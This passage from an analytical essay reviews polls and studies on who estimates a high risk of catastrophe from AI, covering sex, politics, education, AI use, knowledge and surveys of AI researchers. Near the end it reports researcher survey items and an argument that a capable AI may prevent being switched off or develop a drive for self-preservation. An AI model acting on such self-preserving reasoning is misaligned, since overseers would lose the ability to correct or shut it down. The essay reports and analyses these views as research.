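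Dan Kahan and colleagues proposed an explanation based on cultural identity in 2007. They argued that people resist evidence that an activity is dangerous when their standing among their peers depends on that activity. Men who value hierarchy and individual enterprise often get their status from business and industry, so warnings about industrial hazards threaten their standing more than other people's. Kahan and colleagues found that white men with those values accounted for much of the white male effect. The same mechanism can give people who resent industry's power a motive to exaggerate its dangers.

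If this account holds for AI, white men with hierarchical and individualist values should give the lowest risk ratings, and the gap between men and women should be smaller among people who share values. A survey testing this would need to measure values as well as sex and race. It would also need to account for the status that people can gain from either building AI or warning about it, sometimes within the same company.

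### Education and income

The GovAI report also has one of the more detailed early breakdowns by education and income. Americans read a short definition of AI and five examples of its use, then said how much they supported or opposed its development. Support was 57% among people with a four-year college degree and 29% among those with a high school education or less. It was 59% in households earning more than $100,000 a year and 33% in those earning less than $30,000.

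Graduates tend to earn more, so these two gaps overlap. Zhang and Dafoe therefore used a multiple regression, which estimates the difference associated with each characteristic among people who are alike on the others. They rescaled support to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. (The standard deviation measures how far answers typically lie from the average.)

Suppose, for illustration, that the coefficient for a college degree were 0.3. A graduate's predicted support would then be 0.3 standard deviations higher than that of someone with a high school education or less who had the same sex, income and other characteristics. If support followed a bell curve, that would be the distance from the 50th percentile to the 62nd. The coefficient wouldn't measure the difference between graduates and people who left college early, who aren't in the comparison group. It also wouldn't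 show that sending someone to college raises her support by that amount.

In GovAI's regression, having a degree, having a high income and being male predicted more support for AI. The analysis also included race, but GovAI doesn't list it as a significant predictor. This counts slightly against a white male effect on support for AI, because a divide between white men and everyone else should show up partly as a difference by race.

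The outcome in this regression was support for developing AI. People can support developing AI and still have a high P(doom), as Anthropic's Dario Amodei does. The same survey found that 12% of Americans expected the impact of high-level machine intelligence to be "extremely bad, possibly human extinction", but the regression doesn't show which groups were more likely to give this answer.

Newer results show that support for AI doesn't imply a lack of worry. The Quinnipiac University Poll asked about excitement and concern separately in March 2026, so the same person could report both. The table combines "very" and "somewhat" responses.

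| Group | Excited about AI | Concerned about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 40% | 73% |
| Women | 31% | 87% |
| Four-year degree | 43% | 86% |
| No four-year degree | 31% | 77% |
| Household income under $50,000 | 29% | 79% |
| $50,000–100,000 | 35% | 84% |
| $100,000–200,000 | 36% | 83% |
| Over $200,000 | 52% | 76% |
| Republicans | 38% | 78% |
| Democrats | 31% | 89% |

Women were less excited and more concerned than men. Graduates were both more excited and more concerned than people without a degree. Similar shares of graduates (39%) and non-graduates (38%) were very concerned, so nearly all the difference in concern came from people who were somewhat concerned. Non-graduates were twice as likely to be not concerned at all (10% versus 5%).

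Rethink Priorities similarly found in 2023 that people with at most a high school education were slightly more likely not to worry about AI at all, and that people with higher incomes were more likely to worry a little. One possible reason is that office workers expect AI to affect their own jobs. They may also have heard more about AI, and so have an opinion to give.

Excitement rose with income, by 23 points from the lowest band to the highest, while concern was slightly lower in both of those bands than in the middle. Commenting on Quinnipiac University Poll (2025), the computer scientist Chetan Jaiswal said people with higher incomes saw AI as a benefit, while others saw it as a threat. The 2026 figures support his point about benefits more than the one about threat, since three-quarters of the richest group were also concerned.

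The British survey fits this pattern. Students were far more likely than the public to think AI was positive for humanity (43% versus 24%), but about as likely to worry about the economic impact of job losses (68% versus 69%). Students are mostly young, so their optimism may not come from their education.

### Politics

Political differences over AI have changed quickly. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 42% of American liberals in 2023 and 61% in 2026 were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity. Among conservatives, the share went from 45% to 44%. Even if each poll had included only 250 liberals, the 19-point rise would be about twice the margin of error.

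A second poll from 2026 found a smaller divide. The research firm Public First surveyed 2,064 US adults for Politico between 13 and 15 September, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) breaks down the results by 2024 presidential vote. The Blaze emphasises that 17% on both the right and the left thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. But another 17% on the right and 26% on the left saw a significant risk, and 27% and 29% saw a moderate one. In total, 61% on the right and 72% on the left thought the risk was at least moderate.

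That 11-point gap is smaller than YouGov's 17 points, perhaps because Politico asked about the size of the risk and YouGov about concern. The groups also differ, since many people who voted Democratic in 2024 wouldn't call themselves liberal, and moderate voters would narrow the gap.

| Question | Source | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2023 | YouGov | 42% | 45% |
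| Concerned about AI ending humanity, 2026 | YouGov | 61% | 44% |
| At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity, 2026 | The Blaze | 72% | 61% |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, 2026 | The Blaze | 17% | 17% |
| Pause AI development, 2026 | The Blaze | 58% | 44% |
| Concerned that any technology will end the human race | YouGov | 46% | 37% |

"Left" and "right" mean liberals and conservatives in the first two rows, 2024 voters in the next three, and Democrats and Republicans in the last.

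Earlier studies often found the opposite pattern or none. In the GovAI regression, Democrats supported developing AI more than Republicans did. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* found that people one standard deviation more conservative rated driverless cars 0.22 standard deviations riskier and medical diagnosis by AI 0.14 riskier. The difference for AI in general was 0.08, small enough to be due to chance. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found that support for a pause didn't vary with political identity.

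Rethink Priorities did find one difference between the parties over extinction that year. When it asked people to choose the single most likely cause of human extinction, 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI. Far more Democrats chose climate change, which left fewer to choose anything else, so the result doesn't show that Republicans thought extinction by AI was twice as likely.

These studies measured different outcomes, so they can't be combined into a single trend. YouGov's comparison is the most useful because it covers the same concern in both years. A fixed difference in temperament is unlikely to explain the gap, because if liberals were naturally more anxious about extinction than conservatives, the gap should already have existed in 2023.

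A change in who calls themselves liberal could have contributed to the rise in concern from 42% to 61%, but probably doesn't explain all of it. Even if everyone who adopted the label after 2023 was concerned about AI, and those who dropped it were typical liberals, newcomers would have to make up about a third of liberals in 2026 to produce the whole rise.

Partisan cues are a more promising explanation. Few voters have time to study AI, so many take their view from politicians they trust. The Blaze reports that by September 2026, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a bill to ban the development of artificial superintelligence, and President Trump had rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race. Disapproval of Trump could also make liberals more worried about AI without any cue from the left, if they worry more about a dangerous technology when they distrust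 the government overseeing it.

If cues caused the gap, it should have opened after politicians took sides, but two readings aren't enough to show when it opened. YouGov's figure for all adults was 45% in spring 2026, almost the same as in 2023. If liberals are a quarter of adults, a 19-point rise among them would add about 5 points to that figure. So either much of the rise came after the spring, or concern fell among people in the political centre.

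The cues on the right were also mixed. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes a September event in support of tighter control of AI, with both Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, taking part. This may be one reason concern among conservatives stayed level instead of falling.

Only the liberals' answers changed, but that doesn't show that politics swayed only liberals. AI systems became far more capable between 2023 and 2026, and some caused serious incidents, so a person who followed the evidence could have become more worried. Conservatives may have discounted the new evidence because of their politics, liberals may have overreacted because of theirs, or both. Political identity probably influenced how people interpreted the same events, but the gap doesn't show whose estimate is more accurate.

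Party differences also depend on whether people are judging a goal or a policy. A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, described in Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control*, found that about 8 in 10 adults, including most Democrats and most Republicans, thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. But about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Someone can want human control but oppose a slowdown, for example because they think China would pull ahead.

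### Country

Differences between countries are harder to interpret than differences within one, because translation changes the question. English speakers can be "concerned" about something they think is unlikely. If the nearest word in another language is closer to "afraid", fewer people will choose it, even if they think the danger is just as great. People in some places are also more reluctant to disagree with a statement or to choose the ends of a scale.

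The share of people who answer "don't know" can change a country's rank. GovAI used a question from a 2017 European Union survey to ask Americans whether AI and robots require careful management. In the US 82% agreed, compared with an average of 88% in the EU, which put the US among the lowest-ranked countries. But only 6% of Americans disagreed, compared with 7% of Europeans, and more Americans answered "don't know". Among people who took a side, 93% agreed in both places.

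The ranking of countries can also depend on which use of AI people have in mind, which a single score for "attitude to AI" would hide. *Beyond Positive Response Rates* found that acceptance of AI at work in the EU ranged from 16% to 67% depending on the use. People in the Nordic countries were very accepting of AI that improves safety or efficiency, but strongly rejected its use to monitor workers or dismiss them automatically. France and several Central European countries were generally more sceptical.

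Online polls in poorer countries can also mislead because the people who join online panels are often much more educated than the general population. Suppose that graduates make up 20% of a country's adults but 60% of its panel, and that they differ from non-graduates as they do in the American table above. About 33% of the population would be excited about AI, but the poll would report 38%. Pollsters can correct for this by giving graduates less weight, but that doesn't help if the non-graduates who join online panels are unusually keen on technology.

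Researchers can make answers more comparable by having everyone also rate the same fictional people, such as a woman who thinks about extinction from AI once a month and has changed none of her plans. If respondents in one country call her "very concerned" and those in another call her "not very concerned", researchers can adjust for how each group uses the scale. Asking for the probability of an event by a fixed date avoids some of the ambiguity of words like "concerned", but only among people who are used to expressing uncertainty as a percentage.

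## Use of AI, knowledge and life history

People also differ in how much contact they have had with AI, and that contact could raise or lower their estimate of its danger. Someone who uses a chatbot every day may become more worried after noticing how much it has improved since last year, or less worried after noticing its silly mistakes.

### Using AI and working in technology

In YouGov's April 2023 poll about nine possible causes of human extinction, 63% of those who used AI tools somewhat or very often were at least somewhat concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 37% of those who never used them. Frequent users were also more concerned about some of the other causes, but the two groups hardly differed over nuclear weapons (70% versus 69%). YouGov found much the same pattern when it compared young and old, so youth may account for part of the gap.

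Frequent users may also be more likely to give an opinion. When the poll asked about pausing AI development, they were more likely than Americans overall to oppose a pause and at least as likely to support one, because far fewer of them were unsure. If many non-users were also unsure how concerned to be about extinction, that could help explain why only 37% of them were concerned. But it would explain the whole gap between the two groups only if at least 41% of non-users were unsure, which seems too high.

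Frequent users in April 2023 were also an unusual group, since ChatGPT was less than five months old. People who already thought AI was powerful may have been quicker both to try it and to fear it. If using AI made people afraid of extinction, concern should have grown as use spread. YouGov found that the share of Americans who had ever used AI tools rose from 51% in March 2024 to 59% that December. But only 36% were concerned about extinction in December, 10 points fewer than in April 2023. By June 2025 that share had risen back to 43%, according to YouGov (2025). Much else changed over those two years, including the news about AI, so the dip is only weak evidence against the idea that using AI raises concern.

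The June 2025 poll's published results break down answers by AI use for the question about AI's effect on society, but not for the extinction question. Among people who used AI at least weekly, about a third of the sample, 51% expected a positive effect and 27% a negative one. The figures for all adults (26% positive, 47% negative) imply that about 14% of everyone else expected a positive effect. Frequent users were therefore more hopeful about AI's effect on society, although frequent users in 2023 were more concerned about extinction. A belief that AI is very powerful could explain both results. To find out whether use changes estimates, researchers could pay randomly chosen non-users to use AI for a few months and then compare their estimates with those of other non-users.

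Having worked in technology made little difference to people's concern about human extinction in a 2026 poll. Between 18 February and 1 March, YouGov asked 2,177 US adult citizens how concerned they were that "a technology" would end the human race, without specifying AI. Of those who had ever worked in the technology industry, 43% were concerned and 51% were not, compared with 41% and 45% of all adults. The main difference was that fewer of those who had worked in the industry were unsure. Excluding people who were unsure, 46% of current and former technology workers were concerned, compared with 48% of all adults. But this group includes people who did non-technical jobs in the industry, such as payroll, so the result is weak evidence about people who build AI.

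### Knowledge, self-rated and tested

In YouGov's December 2024 poll, 49% of people who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36% of all respondents. Only about 133 of the 1,110 respondents (12%) said they knew that much. These figures imply that about 34% of the other respondents were concerned. The gap was therefore about 15 points, with a margin of error of roughly 12, so it is probably real but could be quite small.

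*Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a later survey of 403 people in the US by the organisation Clearer Thinking, run in October 2025. Participants rated their knowledge of AI and their concern about 16 possible problems, from low-quality AI content to superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at everything). Self-rated knowledge had neither a straight-line nor a curved relationship with average concern. This doesn't contradict YouGov's result, because most of the 16 problems have nothing to do with extinction. Only 10 participants called themselves experts and only one claimed no knowledge, so an effect confined to either extreme would have been hard to detect.

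Self-ratings also measure confidence. Someone who has read three alarming articles may rate their knowledge of AI higher than an engineer who knows how much she doesn't understand. Even a long "AI literacy" scale can have this problem. The 18 items in *A double-edged impact of AI literacy* are statements that people agree or disagree with, such as "I can evaluate the pros and cons of using artificial intelligence". *Diversity in people's reluctance to use medical artificial intelligence* used a better design. It included a multiple-choice test as well as self-ratings, so researchers could compare what people knew with what they thought they knew. However, the test had only three questions, and the risks in the study were those of medical AI.

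Research on AI literacy has mostly measured willingness to use AI, which is a poor guide to P(doom). *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) found that people who understand AI less are usually more open to using it. Differences in how much people feared AI's impact on humanity, or in how capable or ethical they thought it was, didn't explain the link. The results instead fit the explanation that people who understand AI less are more likely to find it magical, and so to feel awe when it does something that seems to need a human mind. An expert's lack of enthusiasm for an AI product therefore doesn't show that she expects a catastrophe.

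Formal training is another measure that doesn't depend on self-rating. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) surveyed 139 students, most of them in computer science or data science. The students rated their concern about 12 named risks, such as bias and autonomous weapons. They also rated the riskiness of 10 uses of AI, such as a platform that ranks job applicants, without being told which risk each one illustrated. Students in AI-related fields were more concerned about the named risks, but saw less risk in the 10 uses and were more willing to adopt the technology. Yu and colleagues call this "risk underappreciation". It could equally be good judgement, since a data scientist may know that a particular product is safer than it sounds. The comparison is imprecise because only 23 students came from other fields.

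Two studies tested how people respond to new information about AI's dangers. Clearer Thinking gave 200 participants a one-sentence definition of each problem and the other 203 a longer description with examples. The longer description of superintelligence included a warning that it could end all life on Earth. Participants who read the longer descriptions were on average 0.14 points more concerned on a scale from 0 to 4, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

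The Harvard event in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* seemed to have a larger effect. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and thinks superintelligence would probably kill everyone, gave a talk. A discussion that included counterarguments followed. Eighty-nine people gave an estimate both before and after the event. Among the 15 who had known little about the subject, 60% moved to a higher range, none moved to a lower one, and the average rise was about 12 points. Of the 10 self-described experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered theirs.

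People who had heard the arguments before didn't arrive with higher estimates than the newcomers, as would be expected if hearing the arguments raises estimates. This is evidence against the explanation that experts didn't move because they had already taken the arguments into account. The expected difference may be missing because the effect of a talk fades, or because self-selection was strongest among the newcomers. Some of the rise may also be politeness towards the speaker, who co-wrote the study. The study had no comparison group, and some of the 40 people who answered only the first survey may have left early because they weren't persuaded.

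### A general tendency to worry

Travis M. also tested how well personal traits predict concern by regressing each participant's average across the 16 ratings on 12 traits: age, sex, education, self-rated knowledge of AI, three measures of conservatism, social class, income, how urban the person's area was, religiosity and spirituality. Only being a woman (p = 0.008) and being spiritual (p = 0.003) predicted significantly more concern. Only spirituality meets the stricter threshold of roughly 0.004 that corrects for testing 12 traits, but the result for sex is easier to believe because so many other polls have found women more concerned.

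Together the 12 traits explained 8% of the variation in concern. In a sample of this size, 12 traits with no connection to concern would be expected to explain about 3% by chance, and a standard correction for this lowers the figure to about 5%. Most of the variation came from things the survey didn't measure. Careless answers can't account for much of it, because random errors largely cancel out when 16 ratings are averaged.

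A trait can produce a big gap in a poll while explaining very little of the variation in answers. If frequent users and non-users were equally numerous, YouGov's gap of 63% to 37% would explain only about 7% of the variation in who was concerned. Someone who guessed each person's answer from their use of AI would be right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. A weak correlation can therefore correspond to a difference that matters. *What's scaring people about AI?*, by Travis M., lists spirituality as the only trait associated with concern about superintelligence, with a correlation of 0.20. But it lists only correlations above 0.15, which is about what a 15-point gap between two halves of a sample would produce, so smaller gaps by age or politics would be left out.

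Concern about one AI problem was a much better predictor of concern about another. The average correlation between any two of the 16 ratings was 0.48, and a single factor accounted for about half of the variation in them. A person who was very concerned about deepfakes was usually concerned about job losses and autonomous weapons too.

This tendency extends beyond AI. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 10% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes of extinction, and 17% weren't concerned about any. If concern about each cause were unrelated to concern about the others, fewer than 1 person in 1,000 would have been concerned about all nine, and roughly 3 in 1,000 would have been concerned about none.

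Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, found a similar link between views on AI and views on road safety. They applied latent class analysis, which groups people with similar patterns of answers, to 5,255 US adults in an August 2024 Pew survey. They formed the groups from answers about AI alone, then compared how serious each group thought various driving hazards were in their community.

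| Group | Share of adults | Typical answer about AI risks | Phone use while driving | Aggressive driving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | Extremely concerned | 1.19 | 1.35 |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | Very concerned | 1.20 | 1.41 |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | Somewhat concerned | 1.39 | 1.61 |
| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Mixed, often low | 1.45 | 1.55 |

The last two columns are average ratings from 1 to 3, and a lower number means a more serious problem.

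Rafe and colleagues conclude that concern about driving rises steadily with concern about AI. The figures look more like a split in two, since the two groups more worried about AI report similar levels of concern about driving and the other two report noticeably less. None of the questions was about extinction.

Some of these links may come from how people fill in surveys. A person who likes strong answers will tick "extremely concerned" on questions about any subject. The latent class method assumes that answers to different questions are unrelated within a group, but in this study 26 of the 36 pairs of AI questions were still related within groups. Many of those pairs used the same five-point scale.

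Age, sex, politics and other demographic traits did little to predict who belonged to which group. Their fit was 0.025 on a scale from 0 (no predictive value) to 1 (perfect prediction). Men had about twice women's odds of being AI Ambivalent rather than Concerned Pragmatists. People aged 65 and over were less likely than those aged 30 to 49 to be in either the most alarmed group or the least concerned one.

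Personality may explain some differences in views of AI that demographics don't. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes towards AI*, found that more agreeable people had more positive attitudes to AI, while people prone to believing conspiracy theories had more negative ones. These findings are about AI in general, so they may not apply to estimates of catastrophe. A survey that tests whether a trait influences estimates of AI risk should also ask about an unrelated danger, such as asteroids or drunk drivers. If the trait predicts concern about both equally well, its influence probably has little to do with AI in particular.

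### How lived events shape expectations

The best-known evidence that life history affects expectations comes from finance. Ulrike Malmendier and Stefan Nagel (2011), in *Depression Babies*, asked whether people who have lived through poor stock returns take fewer financial risks. They used surveys of American households from 1960 to 2007, and for each household they calculated an average of the stock returns since the birth of its head. The weight on the return from k years ago was proportional to

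(age − k)^λ

where λ (lambda) is a number estimated from the data. If λ were zero, every year of life would count equally. Their estimates were mostly between 1 and 2, which means that recent years count more but distant ones still matter. With λ at 1.5, last year's return makes up about 8% of a 30-year-old's average and under 4% of a 70-year-old's, so a crash should affect the young more.

Malmendier and Nagel compared households in the same year, so that everyone faced the same economy, and controlled for age, income and wealth. They could separate the effect of experience from those of age and birth year because stock returns go up and down, so experience doesn't rise or fall in a straight line with either. For example, a 30-year-old in 1980 had lived through poor returns for much of her adult life, while a 30-year-old in 2000 had mostly seen good ones.

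Households whose experienced returns were at the 90th percentile were roughly 10 percentage points more likely to own stocks than those at the 10th. People with worse experiences also expected lower future returns, so experience seems to have changed their forecasts as well as how much they disliked risk. The returns people had lived through influenced them more than those from before they were born, which anyone could have looked up.

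Experience and reading can also lead to different judgements of rare events. In *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) gave people a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32. Of those who read these odds, 64% chose the certain loss. Others had to learn the odds by pressing two buttons as often as they liked and seeing what came up, and only 28% of them chose the certain loss.

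Small samples explain much of the difference. People typically pressed each button about seven times, and the chance of seeing no large loss in seven tries is 0.9^7, or about 48%. Nearly half of them would have had no sign that the risky button was dangerous. The difference here is larger than in most such experiments. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) pooled many of them and found an average gap of about 10 percentage points.

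Everyone knows about extinction from AI only from descriptions, but people who use AI daily have also had hundreds of experiences in which nothing terrible happened. In 2023, frequent users were nevertheless more concerned than people who had only read about AI, which is the opposite of what we would expect if those experiences had reassured them as the button presses did. Perhaps using AI also showed them how capable it was, or perhaps they were worried before they started. Harmless chats are weak evidence of safety in any case, because most arguments that AI could cause extinction are about systems far more capable than the ones people have used.

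### Children, pandemics and past technology scares

Having children, living through a pandemic and having seen earlier technology scares pass could all influence estimates of AI risk. The surveys above didn't compare people on any of these experiences, so their effects are conjecture for now. The closest evidence is the King's College London finding that mothers worry more than fathers about AI and their children's careers, but it compares parents only with each other and concerns only jobs.

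Parents have more at stake in the distant future, which could make them more concerned without changing their probability estimates. A survey that simply compared parents with non-parents would be hard to interpret, since parents are older on average and some people may decide against having children because they expect a catastrophe. It would be better to survey the same people before and after their first child is born.

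The effect of Covid-19 is harder to study because the pandemic reached almost everyone at once, which leaves no comparison group. If people weighted their past experiences as Malmendier and Nagel's investors did, 2020 would count for about 7% of a 24-year-old's experience in 2026 and 3% of a 70-year-old's. But it isn't clear which lesson people would draw from the pandemic. One person may remember that a disaster experts had warned about for years happened, and another that humanity was never close to extinction. Researchers could instead compare people of the same age who were affected to different degrees, such as those who lost a close relative and those who didn't.

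Having seen past scares come to nothing may not explain why older Americans were less concerned about extinction from AI in 2023. People over 65 lived through decades of warnings about a nuclear war that never happened, yet they were as concerned about nuclear weapons as young people were. If seeing a danger pass made people discount it, they should have been less concerned. Many older Americans also remember the warnings that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. They could have concluded that the warnings were exaggerated or that the preparations worked, since one reason so little went wrong is that programmers spent years fixing the fault. A survey could ask people what they remember of that scare, and why they think it passed, before asking for their estimate of AI risk.

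## Surveys of AI researchers and other specialists

AI researchers read the same papers and publish at the same conferences, so ignorance of AI can't explain as much of their disagreement as it might among the public. Yet Kauk notes that in a 2023 survey by the research organisation AI Impacts, their estimates of the risk of extinction or similar disempowerment ranged from 0% to 100%.

In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, AI Impacts surveyed people who had recently published in leading AI venues. It also asked when they expected "high-level machine intelligence", defined as unaided machines being able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This is a stricter standard than most definitions of AGI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports that the researchers' combined forecast for a 50% chance of reaching it was 2061 in the 2016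 survey, 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives 2042 for the 2024 survey.

The median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024, but opinion changed less than that suggests. On the published figures, the share of respondents giving at least 10% rose from about 47% to 51% across the survey's three wordings, and the mean on the main question rose from 16.2% to 18.3%. People usually answer in round numbers, so with nearly half already giving at least 10%, a few more high answers were enough to move the median from 5% to 10%.

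A much smaller Cybernews survey of 103 AI researchers gave a similar result in October 2026. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of them put the chance of a catastrophe caused by AI this century at 10% or more.

### Where researchers studied and how long they have worked

In the 2016 survey, which Grace and colleagues published in 2018, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in about 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in about 74. That 44-year gap is more than twice the 19 years by which the whole field's forecast moved between 2016 and 2024.

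Grace and colleagues found a significant gap in the same direction in 2022 and 2023, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Where someone studied at 20 is a personal factor that gives no information about AI, but it may correlate with factors that do, such as the branch of AI a person works in. Researchers educated in Asia may also be younger on average, or understand "every task" differently. Comparing researchers of the same age and specialism would show how much of the gap remains.

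In 2023, researchers educated in Asia, who had earlier timelines, also gave higher median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. This makes sense if earlier advanced AI leaves less time to make it safe, though a pattern between groups may not hold for individuals within them.

Seniority had little effect on the probability researchers gave to "extremely bad" outcomes. If decades of seeing AI fall short of expectations made researchers less worried, the most senior should have given lower estimates. But that may not have been their experience. In 2023, 60% of respondents said progress in their area had been faster in the second half of their time working in it, and 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

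AI Impacts also compared researchers in industry and academia, and both groups gave a median of at least 5% for extinction or disempowerment. This is weak evidence that where researchers work makes little difference to their estimates, because two groups can share a median of 5% but differ a lot in how many members give 30%.

### Sex and minority status among specialists

Women in the 2023 survey generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, than men did. In the national polls, by contrast, women were more negative about AI than men.

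Two other surveys of specialists are closer to the national pattern. In 2022, Julian Michael and colleagues asked language-technology researchers whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Of the 327 participants, 36% agreed. Agreement was higher among women (nearly half) and members of under-represented minorities (about half). One possible reason is that people from groups that AI systems have already treated unfairly have less faith that anyone can manage more powerful systems.

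In Pew's 2025 survey, 56% of US experts on AI expected it to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of US adults, Portfolio reports. Among the experts, over six in ten men expected a positive effect, but only a little over a third of women did. That gap of more than 25 points is large for people in the same profession, though smaller than the 39-point gap between experts and the public.

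These results are compatible. Someone who expects AI to do moderate harm thinks utopia and extinction are both unlikely, and she wouldn't tell Pew that she expects a positive effect. She could also call a catastrophe "plausible" while putting its probability at 2%. So women who work on AI seem to be less optimistic than their male colleagues, but there is no good evidence that they have a higher P(doom). They may be more likely to work on subjects such as bias, in which case some of the gap in optimism would come from what they see at work.

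### Familiarity with safety concepts

Field studied how well specialists know the arguments about AI safety, which the AI Impacts surveys barely covered. He emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses. Most of the people he wrote to had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. He also wrote to about 100 PhD students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship programme where he was doing the study.

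The sample was 66.3% academics, 16.3% people in industry, 9.3% safety researchers and 8.1% others. Those percentages match 57, 14, 8 and 7 people out of 86, which means that many participants probably didn't state their job. The figures for safety researchers come from only eight people.

Participants rated how well they knew eight concepts, from "never heard of it" to "know it well". Four came from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety:

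- The alignment problem is how to make AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests. 47% knew it well or fairly well.
- Scalable oversight means methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than the people supervising them. 23% knew it at least fairly well.
- Instrumental convergence is the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as staying in existence, whatever their main goal is. 21% knew it at least fairly well.
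- Coherent extrapolated volition is the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed. 8% knew it at least fairly well.

(Field's abstract gives the 21% as the share who had "heard of" instrumental convergence. That understates how widely known it is, since 37% knew more about it than the name.)

Participants also rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from 1 to 5. Field based the statements on the most common objections in 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers. The table shows the average rating for six of the statements.

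| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks are generally overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
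| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups hardly differed over whether advanced AI will try to preserve itself, but they differed much more over whether people could switch it off anyway. If a larger sample shows the same pattern, it would be more useful for the groups to discuss whether people could switch off such an AI than whether it would try to preserve itself.

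Field found that the answers formed two clusters. Respondents in the first, which he calls "AI as a controllable tool", tend to agree that AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can turn them off and that the risks are overstated. They also prefer to build AGI sooner. Respondents in the second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", expect AIs to have a drive for self-preservation and think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

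But these are clusters of beliefs rather than people. Field drew them from correlations between answers, which would also appear if experts were spread evenly between the two outlooks. Many experts must hold a mixture, since 77% of the whole sample agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that those risks are overstated, which means at least 20% agreed with both.

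People who knew the safety concepts less well were less concerned. Of those who knew scalable oversight at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Of those who knew instrumental convergence, 29% agreed that future AIs will be mere tools, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field reports a correlation of −0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks of AI are overstated. He calls this link strong in his conclusion, but a correlation of that size means that familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers.

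The few safety researchers may also account for much of the link. Their average score of 1.29 on the off-switch statement is too low for any of them to have agreed with it. If they all knew scalable oversight, as seems likely, leaving them out would raise agreement among those who knew the concept from 15% to about 22%. In groups this small, a gap between 22% and 41% could be due to chance.

### Does knowledge cause concern?

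Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Some concepts in that research are arguments as well as terms, so learning them could well change a person's estimate. For example, an AI can't achieve its goal, whatever the goal is, if it is switched off, so a capable system may have a reason to prevent that. Someone who has never heard this argument may assume that an off switch removes the risk.

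Field also ran an experiment that could have tested this. He randomly assigned participants one of four short texts, three of which warned about AI or other new technology. The fourth was a magazine article that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people got past this stage, so each text had about 22 readers. The reading took under five minutes. The experiment could have detected a large effect of a short text, but it provides little evidence about what a year of study would do.

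Concern about AI could also lead people to seek out safety research. AI Impacts asked researchers how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about them a lot gave probabilities of extinction or disempowerment that were similar to or somewhat higher than those given by researchers who had thought about them less. Among people who had thought about them "a little" or "very little", the median was 5%, the same as for all respondents. So whether thinking about the subject raises concern or concern leads people to think about it, the effect on a typical AI researcher is probably modest.

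People could learn safety terms and become worried about AI through the same social circle. Field's safety terms come from a fairly small community, and Eliezer Yudkowsky coined one of them, "coherent extrapolated volition". A person who knows that phrase has probably spent time among people, or on websites, where a high P(doom) is normal. Knowing the terms is also an imperfect test of understanding. About half of Field's participants expected advanced AI to develop a drive for self-preservation, though only 21% were at least fairly familiar with the name of the theory that predicts it.

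The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI will cause human extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that the most pessimistic answers, between 60% and 80%, came from three mathematics professors at the same university, Chalmers in Gothenburg. Perhaps they influenced each other, in which case their three answers are closer to one piece of evidence than to three. They could still be right, since one of them may have had a good argument and explained it to the other two.

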